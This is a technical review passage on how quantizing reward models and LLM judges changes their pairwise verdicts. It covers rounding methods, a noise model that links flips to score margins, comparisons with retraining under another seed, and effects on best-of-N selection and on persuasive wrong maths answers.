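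*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) mentions reports that the same open-weight model performs differently across providers, and lists prompt templates, quantization and serving software among the likely reasons. Kasa and colleagues cite a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by as much as 16.6 percentage points, which is larger than most effects of quantization.

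A provider can also replace the model behind an unchanged name. The verdicts may then change, but, as Chen and colleagues note, the user has no access to the judge's internal state. Users can check for changes by having the judge rate a fixed set of answer pairs several times on one day, then repeating this later. If verdicts from different months disagree more than verdicts from the same day, something has probably changed, though the test doesn't show whether it was the weights or the way the provider runs them. Downloading an open-weight judge keeps the weights fixed, but batch effects can still change its verdicts.

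### The same recipe with another seed

Training a reward model involves random choices, such as the initial weights of the new scoring layer and the order of the training pairs. A number called the seed determines these choices. Training with two different seeds produces two models with different weights, and both are equally valid results of the same training procedure.

The models can disagree because many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses "predictive multiplicity" for conflicting predictions from models with nearly the same accuracy. A related term, "underspecification", is used when a training procedure produces models that perform similarly on data like the training set but differently on other data.

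The experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues mentioned earlier demonstrated this early on in reward models. They trained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights, using different initial weights and different samples of the same text collection for each version. For each task, they then fine-tuned every version into five reward models with different seeds, which made 25 reward models per task and size.

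Their accuracies were nearly equal. The largest models averaged 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on helpful conversation, with standard deviations below one percentage point. But by the formula in the previous section, two models with 71.4% accuracy can disagree on up to 57% of pairs. On both tasks and at all three sizes, models with different pretraining seeds made different best-of-16 choices more than half the time. Random choices would differ 94% of the time, so the models still agreed much more often than chance.

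Reward models that shared a pretrained base agreed more with each other. This matters for choosing a baseline, because teams usually retrain a reward model from the same base, and the "more than half" figure is for a bigger change than that.

### Why reinforcement learning widens the gap

All the copies learn to rank answers like those in the training pairs in similar ways. For unfamiliar answers, each copy extrapolates, and its scores depend partly on its starting weights. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards answers that one reward model scores highly. Some of those answers are good, but others exploit errors in that model that the other copies may not share. As training continues, the policy's answers also become less like those in the original pairs.

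Eisenstein and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings of fresh summaries every 2,000 training steps. The average rank correlation between models fell during training, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak. It fell further for models with different pretraining seeds. A milder form of the same effect occurs in best-of-N, where a reward model scores its own top choice higher than other reward models do. This gap persisted with larger models.

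The baseline disagreement between copies trained with different random seeds depends on which answers they score. Two copies may agree on a benchmark but disagree on answers from a policy trained against one of them. Models can also agree and still be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues found wordy, unhelpful replies that every model in a group overrated.

### Scores vary more than margins

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. On a scale from 1 to 20, the models' scores for the same answer typically had a standard deviation of about 2. Much of this may come from constant shifts in score between models, which cancel out of the margin between two answers and so don't change the verdict.

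| RewardBench section | Mean variance of the chosen answer's score | Mean variance of the margin | Median variance of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Chat Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Most of the variation in scores across the ten models affects both answers alike and cancels in the margin. If the models' errors on the two answers were unrelated and equally large, the variance of the margin would be about twice that of a single score, or roughly 8 to 11, but the actual values are much lower.

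Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the models can disagree in their preferences as well as their scores. The variances alone don't show how often verdicts flip, because that also depends on the margin between the two scores. A standard deviation of 0.1 flips more verdicts when the typical margin is 0.05 than a standard deviation of 1.5 does when the typical margin is 6. Some of the variation could also come from stretching of the whole scale, which doesn't change any verdicts.

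A comparison of ten models may also understate the effect of full retraining if the models share most of their weights. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes a ten-model experiment with similar score variances, in which training changed only the scoring layers on top of one frozen base model. Retraining normally changes the base model too, so the copies can differ more.

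More recently, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tested five seeds on RewardBench 2. The overall score varied by about 1.1 percentage points, but one category varied by 7.2. These are differences in accuracy, so the share of verdicts that flipped could be larger. None of these studies counts flipped verdicts on RewardBench between two current reward models that differ only in their seed, so there is no direct reseeding figure to compare with Shewale and colleagues' 1.1–12.3%.

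### What the baseline excuses

Suppose quantizing a reward model flips 4% of its verdicts and retraining it with another seed flips 8%. If the developers picked the original seed arbitrarily, they would have been equally willing to use the reseeded model. The 4% then gives them little reason to think quantization made the model worse, provided its accuracy holds up and the flips don't all favour the same kind of answer, such as longer ones.

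If a hospital has checked a reward model's verdicts on 500 medical questions, the results don't automatically carry over to a model retrained with a new random seed or to a quantized copy, because they apply to the particular model tested. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) makes the general point that choosing a different model from an equally accurate set can change real outcomes. It warns that such differences can do harm in medical or legal decisions, though it does not treat them as bad in themselves.

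A change as large as the difference between seeds is also harder to excuse if the team chose its seed for its results. For example, a team might train five reward models with different seeds and keep the one that scores best on the category where *ActiveUltraFeedback* found the widest spread. Another seed would probably score worse there, so a change of that size could erase the advantage for which the team chose the model.

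## How quantization flips verdicts

Quantization needs no randomness, unlike retraining a reward model with a new seed. Rounding the same weights with the same method and settings gives the same copy every time. Apart from a few flips caused by batching and hardware, that copy changes the same verdicts whenever it is run, so a team can count them before deploying it.

The reward models below all use weight-only quantization. The computer stores the weights in 4 bits but converts them back to 16 bits for each calculation, so the hidden states keep their usual precision.

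### Rounding one group of weights

A group of four weights might be 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and −0.04. Four bits can encode 16 values, and a simple scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7, leaving one code unused. The software picks a scale for the group, here the largest absolute weight divided by 7, which is 0.1. It divides each weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores the result. When the model runs, the software multiplies the stored numbers by the scale.

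| Original weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored number | Weight in the copy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.04 |

*"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant whose grid runs from the smallest weight in the group to the largest. With b bits, the step between neighbouring values is (largest − smallest) / (2^b − 1). Going from 4 bits to 8 makes the steps 17 times smaller.

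Sharing a scale saves memory, since one 16-bit scale for 128 weights adds only an eighth of a bit per weight. But a single large weight coarsens the grid for its whole group. If the first weight above were 2.80 instead of 0.70, the scale would be 0.4 and the other three weights would become −0.4, 0 and 0.

Group size, the number of weights that share a scale, can matter more than the number of bits. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) quantized a 421-million-weight model that picks one of several named options. At 4 bits, using one scale for each weight matrix changed 76% of its decisions. Using one scale per channel changed 9.6%, and using one for every 32 weights changed 5.5%.

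The leftover errors pass into the layer's output. If the four inputs to the weights in the table are 1, 2, −1 and 3, the original weights give −0.20 and the rounded ones give 0. The next layer then works from a slightly wrong input and adds its own rounding errors, and so on up to the scoring layer. Many of the errors cancel, but each answer's score is usually still slightly wrong. The margin changes by the difference between the two answers' errors.

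### Four 4-bit methods

Round-to-nearest INT4 uses evenly spaced values, as in the table. NF4 and FP4 also round each weight to the nearest available value, but their values are unevenly spaced.

NF4's designers assumed that weights roughly follow a bell curve, so its 16 values lie close together near zero, where most weights are, and further apart towards the ends. FP4 is a floating-point format with one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit. Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, list the positive values of the standard hardware version as 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6; it also includes zero and the matching negative values. Software versions may differ in detail.

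GPTQ chooses which grid value to round each weight to. It runs sample texts, called calibration data, through the model and records the inputs to each layer. It then looks for grid values that keep the layer's output on those inputs close to the original, even if some weights move further than they would if rounded to the nearest value. After rounding some weights, it adjusts the rest to compensate for the error.

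Suppose two weights are both 0.34, the grid has steps of 0.1, and the two inputs are always equal in the calibration data. Rounding to nearest makes both weights 0.3, so with inputs of 1 the output drops from 0.68 to 0.60. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.3, adds the lost 0.04 to the second, and rounds that 0.38 to 0.4. The output is 0.70, which is closer to the original. But the correction relies on the inputs staying equal. If a new text produces inputs of 1 and −1, the original output and the round-to-nearest output are both 0, while GPTQ's is −0.1.

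Shewale and colleagues tested all four methods. They used groups of 128 weights for INT4 and GPTQ, and groups of 64 for NF4 and FP4, so differences between methods may partly reflect group size. They calibrated GPTQ on 512 pairs of chat answers and 1,200 pairs of answers to school maths problems.

### Churn in eight reward models

Six of the eight reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and share a training recipe. Four of these started from Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights, and two from Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion. The other two, with 2 and 3 billion weights, belong to the GRM family, which has a different recipe. Shewale and colleagues did not run GPTQ on the GRM models, which leaves 30 combinations of model and method.

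Each quantized copy scored the same 2,985 RewardBench pairs as its full-precision version. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the full-precision verdict, whether or not the full-precision verdict was right. The table shows six of the results and lists each Skywork model under the name of its base model.

| Reward model | Method | Churn | Change in accuracy (points) | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
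|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | INT4 | 12.33% | −4.96 | 258 | 110 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | 9.18% | −4.22 | 200 | 74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | NF4 | 3.99% | −0.03 | 60 | 59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | INT4 | 3.02% | −0.34 | 50 | 40 |
| Qwen3-8B | INT4 | 1.61% | −0.74 | 35 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPTQ | 1.11% | −0.10 | 18 | 15 |

The NF4 copy of Llama-3.2-1B changed 119 verdicts and the INT4 copy of Qwen3-8B changed 48, yet the 8B copy lost more accuracy. Still, accuracy fell in all 30 combinations. For the Skywork models, the drop was statistically clear in 15 of 24 cases after correction for multiple tests, and the three copies with the most changed verdicts also lost the most accuracy. Shewale and colleagues are therefore somewhat too strong in calling accuracy "close to blind" to these changes. A large drop in accuracy is a reliable warning that many verdicts have changed, but in these data a small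 drop can occur when anywhere from about 1% to 4% of verdicts change.

Their figures suggest that the choice of model matters more than the choice of quantizer, although they write the opposite. INT4 flipped 1.3 to 1.8 times as many verdicts as NF4 on the same Skywork model. Going from 8 billion weights to 0.6 billion raised churn more than fivefold under NF4 and more than sevenfold under INT4.

The choice of quantizer still matters. FP4 flipped more verdicts than NF4 in all eight reward models, and nearly twice as many in the smallest (12.26% against 6.83%). This is particularly important because FP4 is the default when the popular bitsandbytes library loads a model in 4 bits.

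Verdicts also flip more often on some types of question than on others. Churn reached 12–13% on pairs where one answer is tempting but doesn't follow the instructions, and 8.5% on code for the 1B model. On easy chat pairs it stayed in the low single digits.

### A noise model of flips

Shewale and colleagues explain the pattern with a one-parameter model. Let m be the full-precision margin between two answers. Quantization changes it to m + ε, where the error ε differs from pair to pair. They assume that ε doesn't depend on m and follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise scale. A normal distribution is a natural guess because each ε combines many small rounding errors.

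If m is positive, the verdict flips when m + ε falls below zero, which requires ε to be less than −m. If m is negative, the verdict flips when ε is greater than |m|. The bell curve is symmetric, so both events have the same probability:

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

Finding σ takes no count of flips. It is the standard deviation of the differences between the quantized margins and the original ones. For Qwen3-0.6B under NF4, σ was 1.31 over 6,765 comparisons, made up of the RewardBench pairs and 3,780 pairs of right and wrong solutions to maths problems. A pair with a margin of 1 is then 1/1.31 = 0.76 noise scales from zero, and Φ(−0.76) is about 0.22. The chance of a flip depends steeply on the margin:

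| Full-precision margin | Probability the original gives its preferred answer | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 22% |
| 2 | 88% | 6% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.1% |

The expected churn for a whole benchmark is the average of these chances over all its pairs.

Across the 30 combinations, between 88.9% and 100% of flips had margins within two noise scales (2σ) of zero, which Shewale and colleagues call the vulnerability window. Most of this concentration follows from assuming normally distributed errors, because a flip outside the window needs an error of more than 2σ in the direction that reverses the verdict, and such errors occur only 2.3% of the time. If pairs were equally common at every margin, the formula would put 98% of flips inside the window.

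The share of pairs inside the window gives a rough estimate of churn. If pairs were equally common at every margin, those inside the window would have an average flip chance of about 20%, so the predicted churn is roughly a fifth of that share. For Qwen3-0.6B under NF4, the window held 24.9% of the comparisons, which suggests about 5.0% churn, compared with 5.2% from the full formula.

### Why small reward models flip more

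The table shows the noise model applied to five Skywork models under NF4, using the same 6,765 comparisons. The maths pairs tend to have wide margins, so churn is lower than on RewardBench alone.

| Reward model | σ | Comparisons in the window | Predicted churn | Measured churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.31 | 24.9% | 5.23% | 3.80% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.75 | 17.9% | 3.65% | 2.45% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.11 | 13.3% | 2.65% | 2.01% |
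| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 11.4% | 2.35% | 1.46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.92 | 7.0% | 1.33% | 0.71% |

Churn depends on how large the noise is relative to the margins, so the noise scale alone is a poor guide to it. Llama-3.2-1B has the smallest σ in the table but the second-highest churn, because Llama-based models in this family give scores that are closer together.

Within the Qwen3 models, σ divided by the standard deviation of the margins fell from 0.34 at 0.6 billion weights to 0.10 at 8 billion. Most of the improvement came from the spread of the margins, which more than doubled, while the noise shrank by only about a third. Larger reward models separate good answers from bad ones more widely, so the same amount of noise overturns fewer verdicts.

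This protection depends on the pairs as well as the model. The NF4 copy of Qwen3-0.6B flipped 6.8% of its verdicts on RewardBench but only about 1.4% on the maths pairs. The 8B model's churn is low partly because RewardBench is easy for it, with the original already getting 95% of the pairs right. A team that uses an 8B reward model to choose between answers of nearly equal quality will have many more pairs in the window than RewardBench does, and should expect more than 1% churn.

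### How well the noise model predicts

Shewale and colleagues tested the formula by measuring σ on the even-numbered RewardBench pairs and predicting churn on the odd-numbered ones. The prediction was too high in all 30 combinations. For Qwen3-0.6B under NF4, predicted churn was 11.8% and actual churn was 7.5%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 2.1% and 1.2%.

Part of the reason may be that σ includes changes that can't flip a verdict. Shrinking every margin by 10%, for example, would raise σ but flip no verdict. INT4 did shrink Qwen3-0.6B's margins on the maths pairs, by roughly 40%. But when Shewale and colleagues, who leave the gap unexplained, added terms for shrinkage and for a constant shift, predictions on new pairs improved in only 17 of 30 combinations and got worse in five of the eight that used INT4.

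The noise model's error is also mostly in harmful flips. It predicted 1.1 to 2.4 times as many of these as occurred, while its count of helpful flips was within 20% of the actual number in 19 of 30 combinations. Correct verdicts therefore flip less often under quantization than the formula implies. Inside the window, wrong verdicts flipped roughly 1.5 to 3 times as often as right ones, but harmful flips were usually still more numerous because 68–84% of the verdicts there were right before quantization.

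The amount of noise, σ, also depends on the texts being scored, even for a single copy. For Qwen3-0.6B under NF4, σ was 1.58 on the even-numbered RewardBench pairs and 1.31 with the maths pairs included.

Counting flips in a sample predicts churn on more data of the same kind better than the noise model does. Shewale and colleagues used 200 RewardBench pairs to predict churn on the rest. The share of flips among the 200 was off by an average of 0.99 percentage points, while the noise model's prediction was off by an average of 2.35.

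The noise model did better when the data changed. Using the churn rate from RewardBench to predict churn on the maths pairs gave an average error of 3.4 points, because the maths pairs have wider margins. The noise model accounts for those margins, and its error was 0.6 points. But a generic curve relating margin to the chance of a flip, fitted to the RewardBench flips, had an error of only 0.3 points. In the other direction, from maths to RewardBench, the noise model was more accurate than the curve, with an error of 1.1 points against 1.55.

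The margin therefore matters much more than the bell curve for predicting flips. Given one flipped pair and one stable pair from RewardBench, the flipped pair had the narrower full-precision margin 92.7% of the time. The value of σ does not affect this ranking of pairs.

### Generative judges flip at wide margins too

Shewale and colleagues also quantized the three generative judges mentioned earlier.

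| Judge | Method | Full-precision accuracy | Predicted churn | Measured churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | NF4 | 84.0% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | INT4 | 84.0% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| Mistral-7B | NF4 | 72.6% | 11.2% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B | INT4 | 72.6% | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NF4 | 67.4% | 20.1% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | INT4 | 67.4% | 23.6% | 37.6% |

These judges changed a far larger share of their verdicts than the 8B reward model, which changed at most 1.6%. They are older general-purpose models that were not specially trained as judges, so the difference may not come from the judge format. INT4 flipped 190 of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts and raised its accuracy by 0.07 points. NF4 flipped 17% of Qwen2.5-3B's verdicts and raised its accuracy by 2.71 points.

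For reward models the prediction was always too high, so a team could treat it as a cautious estimate. For two of the six quantized judges the prediction was too low, slightly for Qwen2.5-7B under NF4 and by a lot for Qwen2.5-3B under INT4. The judges sometimes flipped verdicts that were three to five noise scales from zero, where the formula predicts almost no flips.

In the worst case, INT4 may simply have broken the 3B judge. Two unrelated judges with 67% accuracy would disagree on about 44% of pairs, which isn't far above 37.6%. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found a similar divide in image classifiers at 8 bits. When conversion preserved accuracy, flips were concentrated at narrow margins. For one model, 84% of the flips from one converter were in the tenth of images with the narrowest margins. Conversions that changed a large share of the outputs also flipped confident ones,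 and the margin no longer predicted which outputs would flip.

This wouldn't explain the milder miss for Qwen2.5-7B, which kept most of its accuracy. All these judges gave their verdicts directly, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with judges that write out their reasoning first.

### How GPTQ can reconstruct layers better and flip more verdicts

GPTQ flipped fewer verdicts than round-to-nearest INT4 in five of the six Skywork models. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, where GPTQ flipped 9.18% of verdicts and INT4 flipped 7.04%. NF4 needs no calibration data, but it flipped fewer verdicts than GPTQ in five of the six models, perhaps partly because it uses smaller groups.

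A faulty GPTQ implementation could explain the exception, so Shewale and colleagues checked theirs. They ran 32 RewardBench prompts through Llama-3.2-1B and compared the outputs of the first eight quantized layers with the originals. GPTQ had less error than INT4 in all eight, typically about a third as much.

GPTQ reduces the total error in a layer's output, but only the part of that error that reaches the score and differs between the two answers can change a verdict. Suppose a final hidden state has two values and the scoring layer uses only the first. Quantized copy A gets the first value wrong by 0.1, and quantized copy B gets the second wrong by 0.3. Only copy A's score changes, even though its total error is smaller.

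The measured noise fits this explanation. GPTQ's error in the early layers was a third of INT4's, but the noise scale for Llama-3.2-1B's margins was nearly the same for both, at 1.21 for GPTQ and 1.28 for INT4. The eight early layers are also a small part of the network, so GPTQ's advantage may have faded in later ones.

GPTQ also made more large errors than a bell curve would produce. About 11% of its flips on this model were outside the window, compared with under 3% for INT4. A mismatch between the calibration data and RewardBench could cause such errors, as in the example with inputs of 1 and −1. The calibration pairs came from chat and school maths, while RewardBench also has code and safety questions. This explanation is a guess, because Shewale and colleagues don't report trying other calibration data.

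*Audit at the Precision You Deploy* also gives evidence that the size of a rounding error doesn't determine its effect. The language models in this study had acquired a preference for pandas from another model. Two 4-bit methods, NF4 and HQQ, produced rounding errors that differed in overall size by only about 4%, but HQQ strengthened the preference by 23–30%, while NF4 cut it to less than a third of its 16-bit strength.

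As a remedy, Shewale and colleagues tried optimizing the margins directly, by adjusting the scales of the weight groups to make a copy's margins match the original's. This lowered σ by 11–19% when they started from INT4, but brought no real improvement when they started from GPTQ, where σ changed by between −2% and +7%. They couldn't establish that targeting margins was better than matching scores, and other ways of optimizing might work.

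### What remains unmeasured

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of flipped verdicts for reward models at 8 bits, at fewer than 4 bits, with more than 8 billion weights, or after pruning, which removes weights or layers. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of language model.

Under the noise model, churn should be very low at 8 bits. If σ shrank in proportion to the rounding steps, it would be 17 times smaller than at 4 bits, and churn would fall by a similar factor. Even the 12.3% churn for Qwen3-0.6B under INT4 would drop to about 0.7%. At that level, ordinary variation between reruns and software versions may matter as much as the rounding.

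Measurements on decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options, support this. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of three such models on 307,900 questions. The choices changed on 1.08% of questions for the 0.8-billion-weight model, 1.00% for the 2-billion-weight model and 0.81% for the 4-billion-weight model, while accuracy changed by at most 0.018 points. In a smaller check on the largest model, changing only the software altered 0.83% of choices, and changing only the precision altered the same number.

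The two decision models that Blagojevich and Sunderland tested, mentioned earlier, are larger, and their results cover more formats.

| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights (Q8_0) | 0.88% | 1.04% |
| 8-bit weights and hidden states (FP8) | 2.12% | 1.62% |
| 4-bit weights (Q4_K_M) | 5.79% | 3.50% |
| 4-bit weights and hidden states (NVFP4) | 5.79% | 5.67% |
| Restarting the NVFP4 server with the same settings | 0.83% | 0.92% |

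FP8, which also rounds the values that pass between layers, changed about twice as many decisions as Q8_0, another 8-bit format. FP8 looks harmless on accuracy alone, and Kurtić and colleagues call it "effectively lossless" for Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion weights.

Churn may not keep falling above 8 billion weights. In the table, tripling the model's size reduced churn under Q4_K_M but hardly at all under NVFP4. Many of the questions have more than two options, so the rates are not directly comparable with those for reward models. The 70-billion-weight language model that Dutta and colleagues studied also changed a noticeable share of its answers at 4 bits. For the 405-billion-weight Llama, Kurtić and colleagues report average scores of 86.79 at 16 bits and 86.78 at 4 bits on a set of standard tests, but they do not report how many answers changed.

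Below 4 bits the steps grow quickly, to about twice the 4-bit size at 3 bits and five times at 2 bits. The noise model would predict a matching rise in churn, but it may not apply to a copy that no longer works properly. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, a 3-bit version of the untouched base model named pandas 3–4% of the time instead of 17%. At 2 bits, with all or nearly all layers quantized, the models gave no valid one-word answers. Rababah and colleagues compared individual answers at 3 and 2 bits, but those figures are hard to use because their 8-bit results already show an unexplained jump. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 70 billion weights at 2, 3, 4 and 8 bits, but measured accuracy and confidence, not flips.

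The best available comparison for pruning comes from Khan and Tiwari's small decision model. Deleting six of its 28 layers changed 0.9% of decisions on questions like those in its training data but 9.1% on questions from public benchmarks. Among copies of about 600 megabytes, the best quantized one changed 1.5% of decisions and the best one with deleted layers changed 11.9%.

Margins were also less useful for predicting flips after pruning. Khan and Tiwari fitted a straight line relating the original model's margins to the compressed model's and used it to predict flips on new questions. For rounding, the predictions were within 1.1 percentage points of the measured flip rate. For deleted layers and other kinds of pruning, they were off by as much as 9 points, so a team that prunes a reward model would have to count its flips directly.

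## When flipped verdicts change the outcome

A flipped verdict may do no harm. If two answers are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the reward model prefers, and if the original verdict was wrong, the flip corrects it. Churn measures how unstable the verdicts are, but not whether the instability does harm. Shewale and colleagues ran several tests for harm on maths problems, where software can check the final answers.

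### Different picks, mostly the same answers

The main test used 1,000 problems, half from MATH-500 and half from GSM8K, an easier set of school word problems. A language model wrote 64 solutions to each problem. The full-precision Llama-3.2-1B reward model and its NF4 copy, which lost only 0.03 points of accuracy on RewardBench, each picked one of the 64 as the best.

The original reward model and its quantized copy picked different solutions on 50.3% of problems. Most of these solutions differed only in wording, so the final answer differed on only 4.5% of problems. Quantization turned a right pick into a wrong one on about 14 problems and did the reverse on about 6, a net loss of 0.8 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 1.7, so the copy may be no worse at picking solutions.

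The share of picks that changed rose from 32.6% with 8 candidates to 50.3% with 64, while churn on RewardBench was 4%. RewardBench compares a good answer with a bad one, whereas the best of 64 solutions often has several close rivals, and a small change to any of their scores can produce a new winner.

Shewale and colleagues repeated the test with five more copies, comparing each with its own full-precision version. The table shows the results for 64 candidates alongside each copy's RewardBench results.

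| Copy | RewardBench churn | RewardBench accuracy change (points) | Different pick | Different pick, leaving out ties | Different answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM 2B, NF4 | 2.95% | −0.60 | 21.1% | 14.6% | 2.6% |
| GRM 2B, INT4 | 4.99% | −0.84 | 28.9% | 22.1% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, NF4 | 3.99% | −0.03 | 50.3% | 34.5% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | 9.18% | −4.22 | 61.4% | 42.7% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NF4 | 6.83% | −2.08 | 66.2% | 47.7% | 7.1% |
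| Qwen3-0.6B, INT4 | 12.33% | −4.96 | 82.1% | 65.7% | 9.6% |

For every copy, picks changed at least five times as often as answers, even with ties excluded. The effect on accuracy was small. Of 24 comparisons (six copies at four values of N), only four had intervals that excluded zero. All four favoured full precision, by 0.33 to 1.03 points, and three involved the same copy. This is weak evidence that the copies are less accurate, but it doesn't show that they are as accurate as the full-precision version.

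Ranking the six copies by RewardBench churn nearly matched their ranking by how many picks would change, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Ranking them by loss of accuracy matched less well, at 0.77. The whole difference comes from the NF4 copy of Llama-3.2-1B, which lost the least accuracy of the six but changed more picks than either GRM copy. Churn and loss of accuracy rank the other five identically. Churn is plausibly the better predictor, but only one case in this experiment supports that.

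### Tied scores

Some of the changed picks result from rounding in the scores. These reward models output scores in BF16, which represents numbers between 8 and 16 in steps of 1/16. Suppose exact arithmetic would give solution 7 a score of 9.01 and solution 30 a score of 9.03. Both round to 9, and the software breaks the tie by picking the lower-numbered solution. If quantization then raises solution 30's score by one step, the quantized copy picks solution 30, even though the original model had scored the two equally.

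For Llama-3.2-1B, the 64 solutions to a problem typically shared 32 to 39 distinct scores, and the top score was tied on 12–15% of problems. In 31.4% of the changed picks, at least one version had a tie for first place. If these are not counted as changes, the share of different picks falls from 50.3% to 34.5%. The lower figure probably underestimates real disagreement, because the copy's top-scoring solution may sometimes not have been among the original's tied leaders. Finer scores would likely give a figure between the two.

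Judges that give grades can produce many more ties. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that mark an answer true or false on each of several criteria and add up the marks. If six of eight answers earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. Letting the judge rate the answer from 0 to 10 on each criterion reduced ties in all eight settings tested. Policies trained on these finer grades scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, even though the judge's individual marks were not consistently more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scores also improve best-of-N selection.

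Neither experiment tested the effect of quantizing the judge. A coarse scale should hide many of the small changes quantization causes, but when the judge's score is close to the boundary between two grades, a small change can shift the result by a whole grade.

### Harder problems and open-ended writing

With 64 candidates, the two versions of Llama-3.2-1B picked different solutions for about half the problems in each set (50.4% on GSM8K and 50.2% on MATH-500). But their final answers differed on 1.8% of the GSM8K problems and 7.2% of the MATH-500 problems. Candidate solutions to the harder MATH-500 problems presumably differ more in their final answers, so picking a different solution is more likely to change the answer.

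Even the MATH-500 figure may understate how much users would notice in other kinds of work. Two solutions to a maths problem can differ in wording and still be interchangeable because they reach the same answer. A short story or a letter of condolence has no separate final answer, so every changed pick gives the user a different text. The relevant figure for such writing would be the share of picks that changed, which was between 21% and 82% for these six copies. Nobody seems to have measured that share for open-ended writing, and it would be lower if the reward model scored the candidates further apart than it scores maths solutions.

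A different story isn't necessarily worse, and small differences in quality are hard to judge. *LitBench* (2025), a test of evaluators for creative writing, found that the best of its trained reward models agreed with human preferences on 78% of pairs. A verdict from an evaluator with that error rate is weak evidence about which of two stories of similar quality is better.

Shewale and colleagues used the full-precision 8B Skywork model to judge the maths solutions on which the two versions of Llama-3.2-1B disagreed. It preferred the original's choice 49.7% of the time, which is about chance. Most of the disputed solutions had the same final answer, so the 8B model was mainly comparing explanations, and the comparison showed no overall loss of quality. However, the 8B model comes from the same family as the models it was judging and may make the same mistakes.

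### Persuasive wrong answers

The wrong solutions in these tests were ordinary mistakes. Shewale and colleagues instead built 1,260 problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong ones that a language model with 7 billion weights had written to be persuasive. In the table, a model's fooling rate is the share of problems on which it ranks a wrong solution first. Harmful and helpful flips here are changes in the model's top choice.

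| Reward model | Fooling rate, full precision | Fooling rate, INT4 | Harmful and helpful flips, INT4 | Fooling rate, NF4 | Harmful and helpful flips, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.9% | 10.5% | 71, 13 | 7.3% | 27, 9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.8% | 7.5% | 26, 17 | 7.3% | 20, 14 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.2% | 7.0% | 35, 12 | 6.0% | 14, 3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.0% | 6.2% | 14, 12 | 6.3% | 12, 9 |
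| Qwen3-8B | 4.4% | 4.6% | 10, 7 | 4.4% | 6, 5 |
| GRM 2B | 16.0% | 16.5% | 28, 21 | 14.4% | 6, 26 |
| GRM 3B | 9.0% | 10.0% | 23, 10 | 8.3% | 7, 15 |

INT4 did clear damage across the four Skywork models with fewer than 8 billion weights, causing 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones, but 106 of the harmful flips came from the two Qwen models. The two Llama models together had 40 harmful flips and 29 helpful ones, and neither showed a clear effect by itself. INT4 had almost no effect on the 8B model.

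NF4 also caused more harmful flips (73) than helpful ones (35) in the smaller Skywork models. In the GRM models it caused 13 harmful flips and 41 helpful ones, making them harder to fool. The effect also varied among generative judges. On individual comparisons between a correct and a wrong solution, NF4 caused 73 harmful and 35 helpful flips in Qwen2.5-7B, but 61 harmful and 125 helpful ones in Mistral-7B. The choice of quantizer is therefore not enough to predict whether a copy will be easier to fool.

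The evaluators that improved under NF4 had made more mistakes than the others at full precision, so flips had more wrong verdicts to correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because INT4 made the same GRM models slightly easier to fool.

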